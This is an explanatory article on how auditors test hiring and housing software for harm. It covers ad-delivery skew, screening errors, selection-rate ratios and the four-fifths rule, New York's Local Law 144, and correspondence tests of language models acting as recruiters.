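# Which harms AI auditors should test for in hiring and housing

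## What an audit of a hiring or housing system examines

Many employers and landlords now use software to advertise openings, rank applicants and recommend whom to accept. An audit is a structured check of this software against stated criteria, after which the auditor reports the result. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the software, and the deployer is the employer, landlord or agency that uses it.

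In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) traces auditing to accountants who verify a company's books, to workplace safety inspectors, and to social scientists who have run field experiments to detect discrimination since the 1950s. Mökander argues that professional auditors in industry mostly provide reassurance, while activist researchers set out to expose an injustice. Both groups now examine hiring and housing software and call the work auditing.

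### From the advertisement to the appeal

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report for the US advocacy group Upturn, describes hiring as a series of small decisions rather than one large one. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, describes a similar series of decisions in renting. Suppose a woman who trained as a mechanic is looking for work, and a mother of two who pays part of her rent with a government housing voucher is looking for a flat.

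Software affects people looking for work or housing before they apply. Social media platforms choose which users see a paid advertisement, even when the advertiser has expressed no preference. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in the UK without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. A female mechanic harmed at this stage never hears of the job, so she has no rejection letter to complain about. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog ruled that Meta's system, which treats Facebook users differently by gender, discriminates indirectly. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports the company's objection.

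The audit next examines search. Rental sites tailor their results to what they know about the user, and advocacy groups and federal officials told GAO that an algorithm may use income or location to push some users away from particular listings. The harm here is steering, which means directing home seekers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a trait such as race. The mother may see plenty of flats without knowing which ones the site left out. In hiring, job boards recommend openings to people, and recruiters search ranked lists of people. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a professional network whose software recommended women as contacts less often than men with similar success rates.

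Screening begins once the two women apply. The mechanic may fill in a questionnaire, play a game marketed as a measure of character, or answer questions on camera while a model scores her words and tone. For the renter, a screening company compiles credit, criminal and eviction records into a report, sometimes with a score or a recommendation to the landlord. The most obvious harm is rejection over a false record. According to GAO, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. Accurate information can also mislead. Rieke and Bogen describe a résumé-screening company whose model had identified the name "Jared" and a history of high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success at work.

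A person usually makes the final choice, although Rieke and Bogen note that the tools often automate earlier rejections. Recruiters may give precise-looking scores more weight than they deserve, a habit called automation bias, and so let a trivial difference decide between two candidates. It is less clear how strong this bias is among recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), a study with one company's recruiters, examines whether the order in which a platform lists candidates also affects who gets chosen. In housing, a landlord may receive a recommendation without the data behind it, and so cannot catch a mistake.

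An audit also examines the terms offered to candidates and renters. Some employers use tools that estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Women and members of some ethnic minorities already earn less, and Fabris and colleagues warn that such tools can reinforce the gap. An employer can offer less to a candidate who would probably accept less. Landlords can use software that recommends rents based on market data. GAO cites University of Pennsylvania researchers who found that during economic growth, owners using this software raised rents and let occupancy fall. Higher rents can harm every renter in a building, whatever their race or sex.

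The last stage is appeal, and most people never reach it. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) reports that when researchers asked renters which company had screened them, only 3% named a screening or consumer reporting agency, while 76% wrongly named their landlord or property manager. Renters who don't know who compiled their report can hardly ask for a correction, so an error stays in it and may affect their next rental application. Job applicants are no better off. Upturn's *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* quote a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, as saying that enforcement had been difficult because employees do not know the technology is being used on them.

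Few auditors follow applicants through every stage. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes audits as offering a "thin slice" of a process and cites a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of those studies went as far as the job offer. The others stopped at the invitation to interview and missed substantial discrimination that came afterwards.

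The same thing can happen before applications reach the screening tool. Suppose 1,000 people see the mechanic's advertisement, 960 of them men. If a tenth of each sex applies, there are 96 male applicants and 4 female applicants. If the tool then passes half of each group, 48 men and 2 women go forward, and an auditor who looks only at the tool finds equal pass rates. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is a rare attempt at an end-to-end audit. It examined a public employment agency in Barcelona and depended on the agency's cooperation.

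### Harm, and the kinds that the law calls discrimination

For an auditor, a harm is a loss or disadvantage a person suffers because of how a system acts, whether or not any law forbids it. An applicant who is refused housing because of someone else's eviction record is harmed, even if the screening company makes that mistake equally often for everyone.

Discrimination law is narrower because it starts from protected groups, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The US Fair Housing Act lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status. Familial status covers families with children, so the mother of two belongs to a protected group when she looks for a flat. The main US law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does not list familial status, though other federal laws forbid job discrimination based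 on age and disability.

Software with no record of a protected trait can still sort people by it through a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the trait. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer who wanted workers to stay longer and found that distance from home to work was the best predictor of how long they stayed. Distance also correlated strongly with race, because American cities remain segregated. Deleting the race column from the data would not have removed that correlation.

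Disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. In 2019 the US housing department, HUD, charged Facebook (now Meta) with this kind of discrimination for giving advertisers a switch that let them hide a housing advertisement from all men or all women.

Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice counts as discrimination if it has unjustified unequal effects, whatever the intent. Two Black renters with housing vouchers relied on this theory when they sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. They alleged that SafeRent's score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it drew on credit history and debts unrelated to housing and ignored the voucher as a reliable source of income. The parties reached a court-approved settlement in 2024, so the court never made a final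 ruling on whether the score was unlawful.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The auditor may be the vendor's own staff, a firm hired by the vendor or deployer, a regulator, or an outsider such as an academic, a journalist or a campaign group. Writers disagree about whether to call outsiders' work auditing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count journalists and non-profits as third-party auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that such work, despite how much it has uncovered, is not conventionally considered auditing.

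These auditors differ in how much of a system they can see, and those who see the most tend to be the least independent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes internal teams as having full access to the model and its training data, hired auditors as having partial access, and regulators as having something in between. Outside researchers and users usually see only the system's inputs and outputs. But internal teams answer to the company. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and the video-interview vendor HireVue for focusing on fairness measures while neglecting harder matters such as privacy and whether the product works.

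Hired or cooperating auditors face a milder version of the problem. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a vendor of candidate-screening software, in 2020. The company's employees introduced the researchers to the system and helped with the code, but the researchers reached their verdict without the company present. Pymetrics passed, but the audit tested it against its own commitment to fairness, and the company had paid for the study.

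An auditor who can see only a system's outputs can still test it by submitting chosen applications and observing the results. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Such a test can show whether changing an applicant's name changes the score. It cannot show what the developers intended, which matters because much of US law considers intent when assigning blame.

Auditing is also slow when the system returns only a yes or a no. Each answer carries little information because a rejection doesn't show how close the applicant came to being accepted. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor who saw only decisions needed 2,349 queries on average to check whether two groups received favourable decisions equally often, compared with 708 for an auditor who saw the model's raw scores.

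Advertising is even harder for outsiders to audit, because they often have to guess the race or sex of the people an advertisement reached. Imana and Korolova (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, found that wrong guesses can hide a real skew unless the auditor corrects for them. Outside evidence can still carry legal weight. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted research by Global Witness as establishing a presumption of discrimination, even though Global Witness could not see inside Meta's algorithm, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*.

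Decision records show which real people applied, who got through and, if anyone collected the information, which groups they belonged to. An auditor needs many of these records to measure unequal outcomes among the people a deployer has actually judged. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole. The true gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points, but in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 records, and a quarter of samples of 500, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged. The same statistical problem arises in hiring and housing, where a small landlord may take years to make 500 decisions.

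Some harms do not appear in any single deployer's records, however complete. For example, an auditor needs records that track the same applicants across several employers to find people whom software rejected for every job they applied for. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses the first dataset that shows real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant at several employers.

Access to the model itself lets an auditor look for the proxies it relies on, and access to the training procedure shows what the vendor trained it to predict. Companies resist giving more access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of access depends on the task. They trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and measured how closely a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups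 in each model's average predictions. More queries and more computing power helped more than a view of the model's inner layers. But that view was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

These were toy models with five input features, and the exact trade-off may not apply to commercial screening tools. Still, the finding suggests that auditors should negotiate first for data if they suspect a tool treats groups unequally, and insist on access to the model if they suspect the vendor is dishonest.

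### Choosing the question

Access limits what an auditor can find, but the findings also depend on what someone decided to look for. Head and Metaxa teach in *AI Auditing*, a university lecture, that the design of an audit has three main parts: the trait along which people might fare differently, the topic, and the system to examine. The audit does not test anything outside those choices.

A gap of this kind can last a long time, as it did in tests of facial recognition, which some landlords use to control entry to their buildings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' face-recognition systems, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups, although it had the systems and expertise to do so. As a result, Raji and colleagues write, it overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely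 than white men to be misidentified.

An audit that compares only men with women, or Black applicants with white ones, can miss harms that newer tools introduce. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that large language models favor résumés they wrote over ones written by people, even when the quality is equal. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models.

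Researchers and lawmakers have proposed five main approaches to auditing these systems. The first, which New York City has written into its law on hiring tools, is to compare the share of each group that the tool passes. The second is to change only a detail that signals a protected trait, such as the name on an application, and see whether the decision changes, as field researchers have long done with human employers and landlords. Third, some auditors ask whether the tool measures what its vendor says it measures, and whom its errors harm. Fourth, others would draw up a wider list of harms together with the applicants and renters who face them. The fifth approach is to look across many employers or landlords at once for people whom the same or similar software shuts out everywhere they apply.

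## Testing for unequal selection rates

Many civil rights lawyers think the first harm an auditor should look for is a gap in selection rates, such as a tool passing half of the men who apply but a third of the women. They think the auditor can investigate the cause later. New York City built this view into Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has calculated its selection rates within the past year.

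Selection rates are a good place to start because auditors need little information to compare them. A tool can pass fewer women even if nobody at the company intended it to, so the auditor doesn't need to prove intent. The auditor also doesn't need to see the model, because the deployer's decision records are enough to compare outcomes even if the vendor reveals nothing. The alternative is to check that every stage of hiring follows a fair process, but *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* (Goodman, 2025) concludes that AI tools are too opaque for this to work.

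Comparing pass rates also catches discrimination through proxies. Goodman imagines an employer who wants a tool to predict good attendance. Programmers can forbid the model to screen out people who are ill or may become pregnant, but a model trained on enough data will probably use other features that track illness and pregnancy, and the employer may never notice. The auditor doesn't have to work out which feature was responsible, but does have to know which applicants belong to which group. Goodman accepts that applicants must therefore disclose private information and let someone keep it.

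In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) add, from their work at the auditing company Eticas, that comparing selection rates is practical on a live system because it requires no "true labels", which here would be a record of who would have done the job well. Employers seldom have such a record because they never see how the people they reject would have performed.

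### Rates, ratios and chance

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{applicants in the group whom the tool passes}}{\text{all applicants in the group}}$$

The impact ratio compares each group with the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

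Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a gap large enough to call for scrutiny. *Questions & Answers*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guide to the rule, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

A ratio gives the size of a gap but no idea of whether luck could have produced it. For that, auditors can use a significance test, such as the two-sample z-test:

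$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would create if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

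Suppose one tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio for B | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 600 (40%) | 156 of 400 (39%) | 0.975 | 0.3 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap is not statistically significant. The tool passed 28.2% of all applicants for that job, and with 100 people in group B, chance typically produces a gap of about 5 percentage points. The actual gap is 9 points, or 1.8 times as large ($z = 1.8$). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Three more passes in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.8. None of this shows that the tool is fair, since with four times as many applicants and the same rates, $z$ would be 3.6.

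Job 2 has the milder ratio and the stronger evidence. Its gap is 15 points, and both groups are fairly large.

When the auditor adds the two jobs together, both gaps almost disappear, but only because the groups applied for different jobs. Two-thirds of group A applied for job 1, where the tool rejects most people, and this pulled A's overall rate down to 40%. Three-quarters of group B applied for job 2, where the tool passes about half, and this pulled B's overall rate up to 39%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: group B did worse in each job, yet the overall rates look equal.

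Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups. Suppose the tool passes 30% of everyone who applies for job 1 and 60% of everyone who applies for job 2, whatever their group. If 100 people from group A apply for job 1 and 300 for job 2, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled rates are 52.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B. The ratio is 0.71, even though the tool passed both groups at the same rate in each job.

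### The 1978 Guidelines

The four-fifths rule is older than hiring software. In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Congress allowed employers to use professionally developed ability tests that were not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Some employers took this to mean they could use any professional test, even one that shut out minority applicants, as long as they did not intend that result. The EEOC issued guidelines in 1966, and the government maintained that intent was irrelevant. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in Griggs v. Duke Power that a practice with an adverse impact on minorities was illegal unless business necessity justified it.

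Federal agencies still disagreed on the details, and by the end of 1976 they had two competing sets of guidelines. Four of them agreed on one text in August 1978 and published it as *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Uniform Guidelines covered interviews and application forms as well as written tests, and the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) later applied the same analysis to algorithms and AI.

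The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. They also warned against applying it automatically. An employer who recruits widely among women may attract unusually many female applicants and unfairly fail the rule, while an employer with such a bad reputation that few women apply may pass it. The rule also misses the mechanic who never saw the job advertisement, because a selection rate counts only people who applied.

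Under the Guidelines, a low ratio prompts an inquiry. The employer must then either change the procedure or justify it, normally by showing that its results are related to job performance. An employer who tries to justify a test should also look for an equally good one with less adverse impact.

The agencies told employers to calculate the ratios separately for each job, which would expose both gaps in the two-job example. Within a job, though, they looked first at the result of the whole selection process, which they called the "bottom line", and usually examined single steps only if that result showed adverse impact. Employee representatives objected that rights belong to individuals. An employer could keep a written test that had nothing to do with the job and screened out many Black applicants, then balance its totals by hiring more of the Black applicants who passed. Those who failed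 the test would gain nothing from the extra hires. The agencies replied that they had limited resources and preferred to pursue employers whose overall hiring was exclusionary, and that a rejected individual could still complain or sue.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, has called their reading of Title VII unconstitutional, and the EEOC plans to rescind them.

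### What Local Law 144 requires

New York applied the Guidelines' arithmetic to the tool itself rather than to the whole hiring process. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool sorts people into types, for example by leadership style, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

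Many tools give a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median. The impact ratio compares these rates. Using the median keeps the calculation the same for every tool, but few employers with hundreds of applicants interview the top half. Suppose two groups of 100 each have 50 people above the median, and the 20 highest scores all belong to group A. The impact ratio is 1.00 because the scoring rates are equal, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see nobody from group B.

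The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. Before using the tool, the employer must publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group and an explanation of where the data came from. The groups are the categories used in the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency now plans to abolish that report too.

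The combined categories go further than the federal rule did. The EEOC's guide said employers need not compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But it still can. If 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool passes 60 Black men, 60 white women, 40 Black women and 40 white men, then men and women each pass at 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. The ratios by sex and by race are therefore 1.00, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67, which only the combined table shows.

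The law requires an employer to publish the ratios but does not require them to meet any threshold, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits published under the law, points out. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that the law requires no action even when an audit finds a ratio far below 0.8. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that an effective external audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. The strongest argument for the law's approach is that 0.8 was never meant to be a conclusive test. But the approach leaves job applicants to interpret a table of ratios themselves.

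The law also permits the pooling that hid both gaps in the two-job example. An auditor may combine records from several employers and does not have to break down the results by employer or job. In the city's illustration, a vendor provides data from several employers and the auditor produces a single set of tables. An auditor who pooled the two jobs above in the same way could publish a ratio of 0.975 and still comply with the law.

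### Objections to the ratio

The most obvious complaint is that 0.8 is arbitrary. In 1978, some employers and professionals told the agencies they wanted a test of statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups objected that the rule allowed a certain amount of unlawful discrimination. The agencies answered that most employers fill too few positions in any one job to rely mainly on significance tests, and that the rule of thumb did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

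The four-fifths rule is defensible as a rough line, but it is strict for tools that pass few people and lax for tools that pass most. If a tool passes 5% of the most successful group, another group fails the rule at 3.9%, a difference of about one person in a hundred. If it passes 95% of the most successful group, another group must fall below 76% to fail, by which point the tool is rejecting its members nearly five times as often. The EEOC's guide gives the example of an employer who disqualifies anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. An auditor whose tool passes nearly everyone should therefore compare rejection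 rates as well.

A significance test also relies on an arbitrary cutoff, conventionally 5%. In a very large sample, it flags trivial gaps. With 50,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 50% and 49%, $z$ is 3.2 and the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98. Under the Guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

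Small samples are a more serious problem. The EEOC's guide describes an employer who hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule can produce large errors, both flagging employers who treat groups equally and clearing others who don't. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found in simulations that the rule often produced false alarms, and that adding a significance test removed many of them.

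Suppose the tool for job 1 really passed both groups at 28%, with 400 applicants in one group and 100 in the other. In roughly one audit in five, one group's selection rate would still be less than 0.8 times the other's by chance. With ten times as many applicants, this would almost never happen.

Local Law 144 makes this worse by dividing the sample into as many as 14 combinations of sex and race and comparing each with the most successful, which may just be the luckiest. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", two groups share the top scoring rate of 75%, and one of them consists of four men. The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still publish its numbers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exemption because it removes some of the groups that they consider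 most vulnerable to bias. In the city's other example, a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is that of Native American women, at 0.789. The auditor could have left them out, because they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants. But their ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had passed 8 of them instead of 7.

The usual remedy for a small sample is more data. The Guidelines, in the text printed by the EEOC (2024), allow investigators to consider results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. This brings back the pooling problem unless the auditor compares like with like, for example by calculating the shortfall within each job before adding the shortfalls together. Group B should have had about 28 passes in job 1 and 153 in job 2 at each job's overall pass rate. It had 21 and 135, roughly 25 fewer in all. The Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard method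 for combining such comparisons, gives a $z$ of 3.7 for the same 1,000 people whose pooled figures gave 0.3. The only extra data auditors need is a record of which job each person applied for.

The last objection is that selection rates do not account for qualifications. If a larger share of applicants in group A hold the licence that a job requires, a perfectly accurate tool will pass a larger share of them. The Guidelines address this by treating the ratio as the first of two steps. A gap in selection rates creates an initial inference of discrimination, which the employer can answer with evidence that the tool measures something the job needs. An auditor who stops after the first step cannot tell whether the licence requirement is necessary.

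Equal selection rates don't prove that a tool is good, either. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a selection-rate ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample. Psychologists feared that a draft of the Guidelines would encourage invalid tests as long as those tests had no adverse impact. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that equal ratios do not show that a model judged anyone's qualifications accurately or treated individuals without bias.

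Local Law 144 requires only the first step. An employer does not have to show that its tool predicts good work, even if its published ratio is 0.70.

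## Testing whether a protected trait changes the decision

A ratio of 0.70 doesn't show whether the tool would have passed a particular woman if she had been a man. Some researchers and lawyers think an audit should test for this harm, where the tool gives a different answer to the same application because the applicant's protected trait is different.

Researchers like this test because it measures whether the trait caused the decision, which selection rates cannot show when applicants' qualifications may differ. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran into this problem in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), when they asked a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than white applicants when only the top rating counted as a pass, but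 at lower rates when the second-highest rating counted too. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified.

The test also suits people who hold that only unequal treatment is discrimination. They think a tool that always gives the same answer to the same application has wronged nobody, even if it passes fewer women. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) link the test to disparate treatment, because an employer who is swayed by an applicant's perceived race has treated people differently, whatever the motive. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) disagree in *What's in a Name?*, arguing that such a test usually varies a name and not race itself, so a gap may be evidence of disparate impact instead.

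The test also has practical advantages. The auditor doesn't need to know any real applicant's race or sex, and can create thousands of applications instead of waiting for a small employer to make thousands of decisions.

### Building the pairs

In a correspondence test, the auditor starts with a base application, ideally a borderline one, and makes copies that differ only in a signal of the protected trait, usually a name. The auditor assigns the names at random, submits the copies, and compares how often each group succeeds.

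*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports the best-known test of this kind on human employers. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained testers to interviews, but no two people are identical, and the testers knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead took real résumés from job sites, removed the names, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from another city. They chose first names that were much more common among Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then dropped a few, such as Jerome, that people in Chicago did not link to the expected race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each, chosen at random, got a Black-sounding name.

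"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés in 2001 and 2002. Employers called back 10.08% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.70% of those with Black-sounding names. The version published in 2004 gives a slightly smaller gap, about 3.2 percentage points. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by 30% for white names but only 9% for Black names, so the gap was wider among stronger résumés. An auditor who tests only weak applications could underestimate the gap.

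Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US companies through the companies' own hiring websites, mostly in four pairs per job. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The ratio of these rates is 0.92, so the employers would pass the four-fifths rule even though they treated the two groups differently. Men and women fared equally on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so pooling employers can hide discrimination here too.

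When both copies in a pair are identical apart from the name, only the pairs with split answers affect the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white name passed, $c$ is the number in which only the Black name passed, and $n$ is the total number of pairs. McNemar's test then checks whether chance could explain the difference between $b$ and $c$:

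$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs, and only the white name passes in 40 of them and only the Black name in 20. The gap is 2 percentage points, and the test statistic is 6.0. If the numbers were 240 and 220, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be only 0.8, because a tool that changes its answer so often in both directions could easily produce a difference of 20 by chance.

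### Language models as recruiters

Gaebler and colleagues were among the first to try this design on language models. They made eight versions of each application from 801 real candidates for teaching jobs in Texas, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Developers have since replaced all eight.

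*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) is a much larger audit, covering fourteen models. The researchers invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. They also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs, using thirteen of the models.

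In the table, a positive gap favours white or male candidates, and a negative one favours Black or female candidates.

| Model | Pass rate, race test | Only white name passed | Only Black name passed | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
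| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
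| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates and men. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and four had no significant race gap. Two of those nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. Ten of the twelve later models in the sex test favoured women.

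Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations of models. They suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the preference for white applicants in its training text, and that developers' later efforts to shape their models' behaviour first reversed the preference and then began to remove it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points, but only one model represents the older generation. Gaebler and colleagues had also tested GPT-3.5, on real teaching applications, and found that it favoured women and minority candidates. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the test as well as the model's age.

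Most of these gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. The lowest impact ratio for race, based on the pass rates, is about 0.93, for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail the rule, because it passed men at about 0.79 times the rate of women. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed nearly everyone, so its ratio for race is about 0.98, but it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones.

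The average gap can also be small when many individual decisions change. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two names in more than a tenth of pairs, but the differences went in each direction almost equally often. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same request. An auditor can measure the noise by submitting exact duplicates.

### Whether newer models still show a gap

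Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

Finding no gap means little if the test could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size in some of the triage rankings. Their method reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest. With extra data on hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place. They used only 12 base profiles in each field, though, and their pooled results don't show that every model treats every kind of applicant equally.

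The order in which the candidates appeared mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, so an auditor who always lists the white candidate first could mistake this for racial bias. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake when rewording the instructions seemed to shift ratings against Black names by 0.32 points. The Black and white names had been attached to different applications, and the shift shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications.

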